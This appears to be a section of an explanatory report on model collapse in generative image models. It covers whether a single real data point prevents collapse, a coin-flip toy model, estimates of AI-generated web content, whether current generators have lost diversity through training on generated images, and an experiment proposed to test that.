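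Part of the dispute is over what counts as collapse. Shi, Wu and colleagues point out that variance usually falls to almost nothing only after an extremely large number of training rounds, and cite earlier work that considers this too slow to matter in practice. But visible quality and variety can fall within a few rounds. One study can therefore find that the error stays bounded while another finds unusable images, and both can be correct.

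### Whether one real data point is enough

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) claims that, in simple statistical models, a single outside data point can prevent model collapse when it is included in every round of retraining. In May 2026, several news reports described this result more broadly. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) says that one human-made data point prevents collapse "in all cases", and Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* adds that this works even if all the other data are AI-generated.

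The simplest case is a coin that lands on heads with probability p. In each round, a program flips the coin M times and sets p to the share of heads. On average p stays the same, but it changes at random from round to round. If a round gives only heads or only tails, p becomes 1 or 0 and can never change after that. If p starts at 0.5, it is equally likely to end at 0 or 1, and it gets there after a number of rounds roughly proportional to M.

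If every round also includes one flip of a fair coin from outside, that flip pulls p towards ½ by about (½ − p)/M on average. Random wandering has a variance of p(1 − p)/M per round. Both the pull and the variance shrink in proportion to 1/M, so a single outside flip per round still matters however many generated flips there are.

The coin no longer gets stuck, but it doesn't stay fair. Jangjoo and colleagues' formula implies that in this case, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 in the long run. The flips then have, on average, two-thirds of a fair coin's variance, or 95% with ten outside flips per round.

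In Jangjoo and colleagues' paper, whether and how well outside data prevents collapse depends on the model and the data's source. They also note that large neural networks have far more parameters than the theory assumes. Their result concerns random drift, whereas guidance and distillation consistently narrow the output. In the toy model, including one real image per thousand preserves about half the variance if the generator loses 0.1% of it per round, but less than 1% if it loses 10%.

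Other theoretical work supports this. In *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) studied models sampled at low temperature, which favours the most likely outputs, much as guidance does. In their idealised loop, the model eventually produces one output almost exclusively. They state that their results still hold when they add limited outside data in every round.

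*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites a more optimistic result, a November 2026 paper by Tirer on how repeated estimates of a bell curve can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. This is compatible with the toy model if the loss per round shrinks at least as fast as that share.

### How much of the web is generated

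The mix of real and generated images in future training sets depends partly on what developers collect from the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026, and that the share is growing faster each year. In a July 2026 snapshot, Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in more than a third of the pages that had appeared since ChatGPT's release. Pew's figure is higher at least partly because it leaves out older pages.

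Both estimates cover text, and no comparable figure for images seems to exist. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) documents many AI images in TikTok and Instagram search results for terms such as "health" and "pope", but gives no overall share. The share of AI-written text is a poor substitute, because a page's text may be AI-generated when its images are not, or the reverse.

Developers can try to remove generated images, but detection is unreliable when people want to avoid it. *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?* (2022) notes that the official Stable Diffusion web applications watermark each image, which makes filtering possible, but that some other software lets users turn the watermark off. Developers can also keep using collections made before generators became popular, but these lack newer material.

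### Whether the loop has already narrowed today's models

None of these experiments shows that training on generated images caused the loss of variety in current generators. The researchers created the loops themselves and knew which images were real. Developers of commercial models mostly don't disclose what share of their training images was generated.

The timing counts against generated images on the web as the cause of the early decline. Per-prompt diversity had already fallen sharply by July 2023, when Stable Diffusion XL came out. Image generators had been easily available to the public for less than a year, so their output probably made up a small share of the pictures online. The argument is weaker for models trained in 2025 and 2026.

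If each generation of models inherited the last one's lack of diversity and made it worse, diversity scores should keep falling, but Google's have risen since Imagen 3. That rise doesn't rule out contamination from generated images, because Google could have offset its effect with better filtering or by rewriting prompts in varied ways.

Some developers deliberately train on generated images, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Distillation is a more direct case, because a student model learns from another generator and usually produces less varied images than that generator does. This loss happens in one round and under the developer's control, but it would become part of a loop if a later model trained on the student's images.

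An experiment could test the effect by training the same generator twice, with the same captions and number of images, but replacing some of the real images with generated ones in the second run. The difference in per-prompt diversity would show how much diversity training on generated images removed. Running the experiment once with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and once with images from a newer model would also show whether the lower diversity of newer models makes this loss larger.
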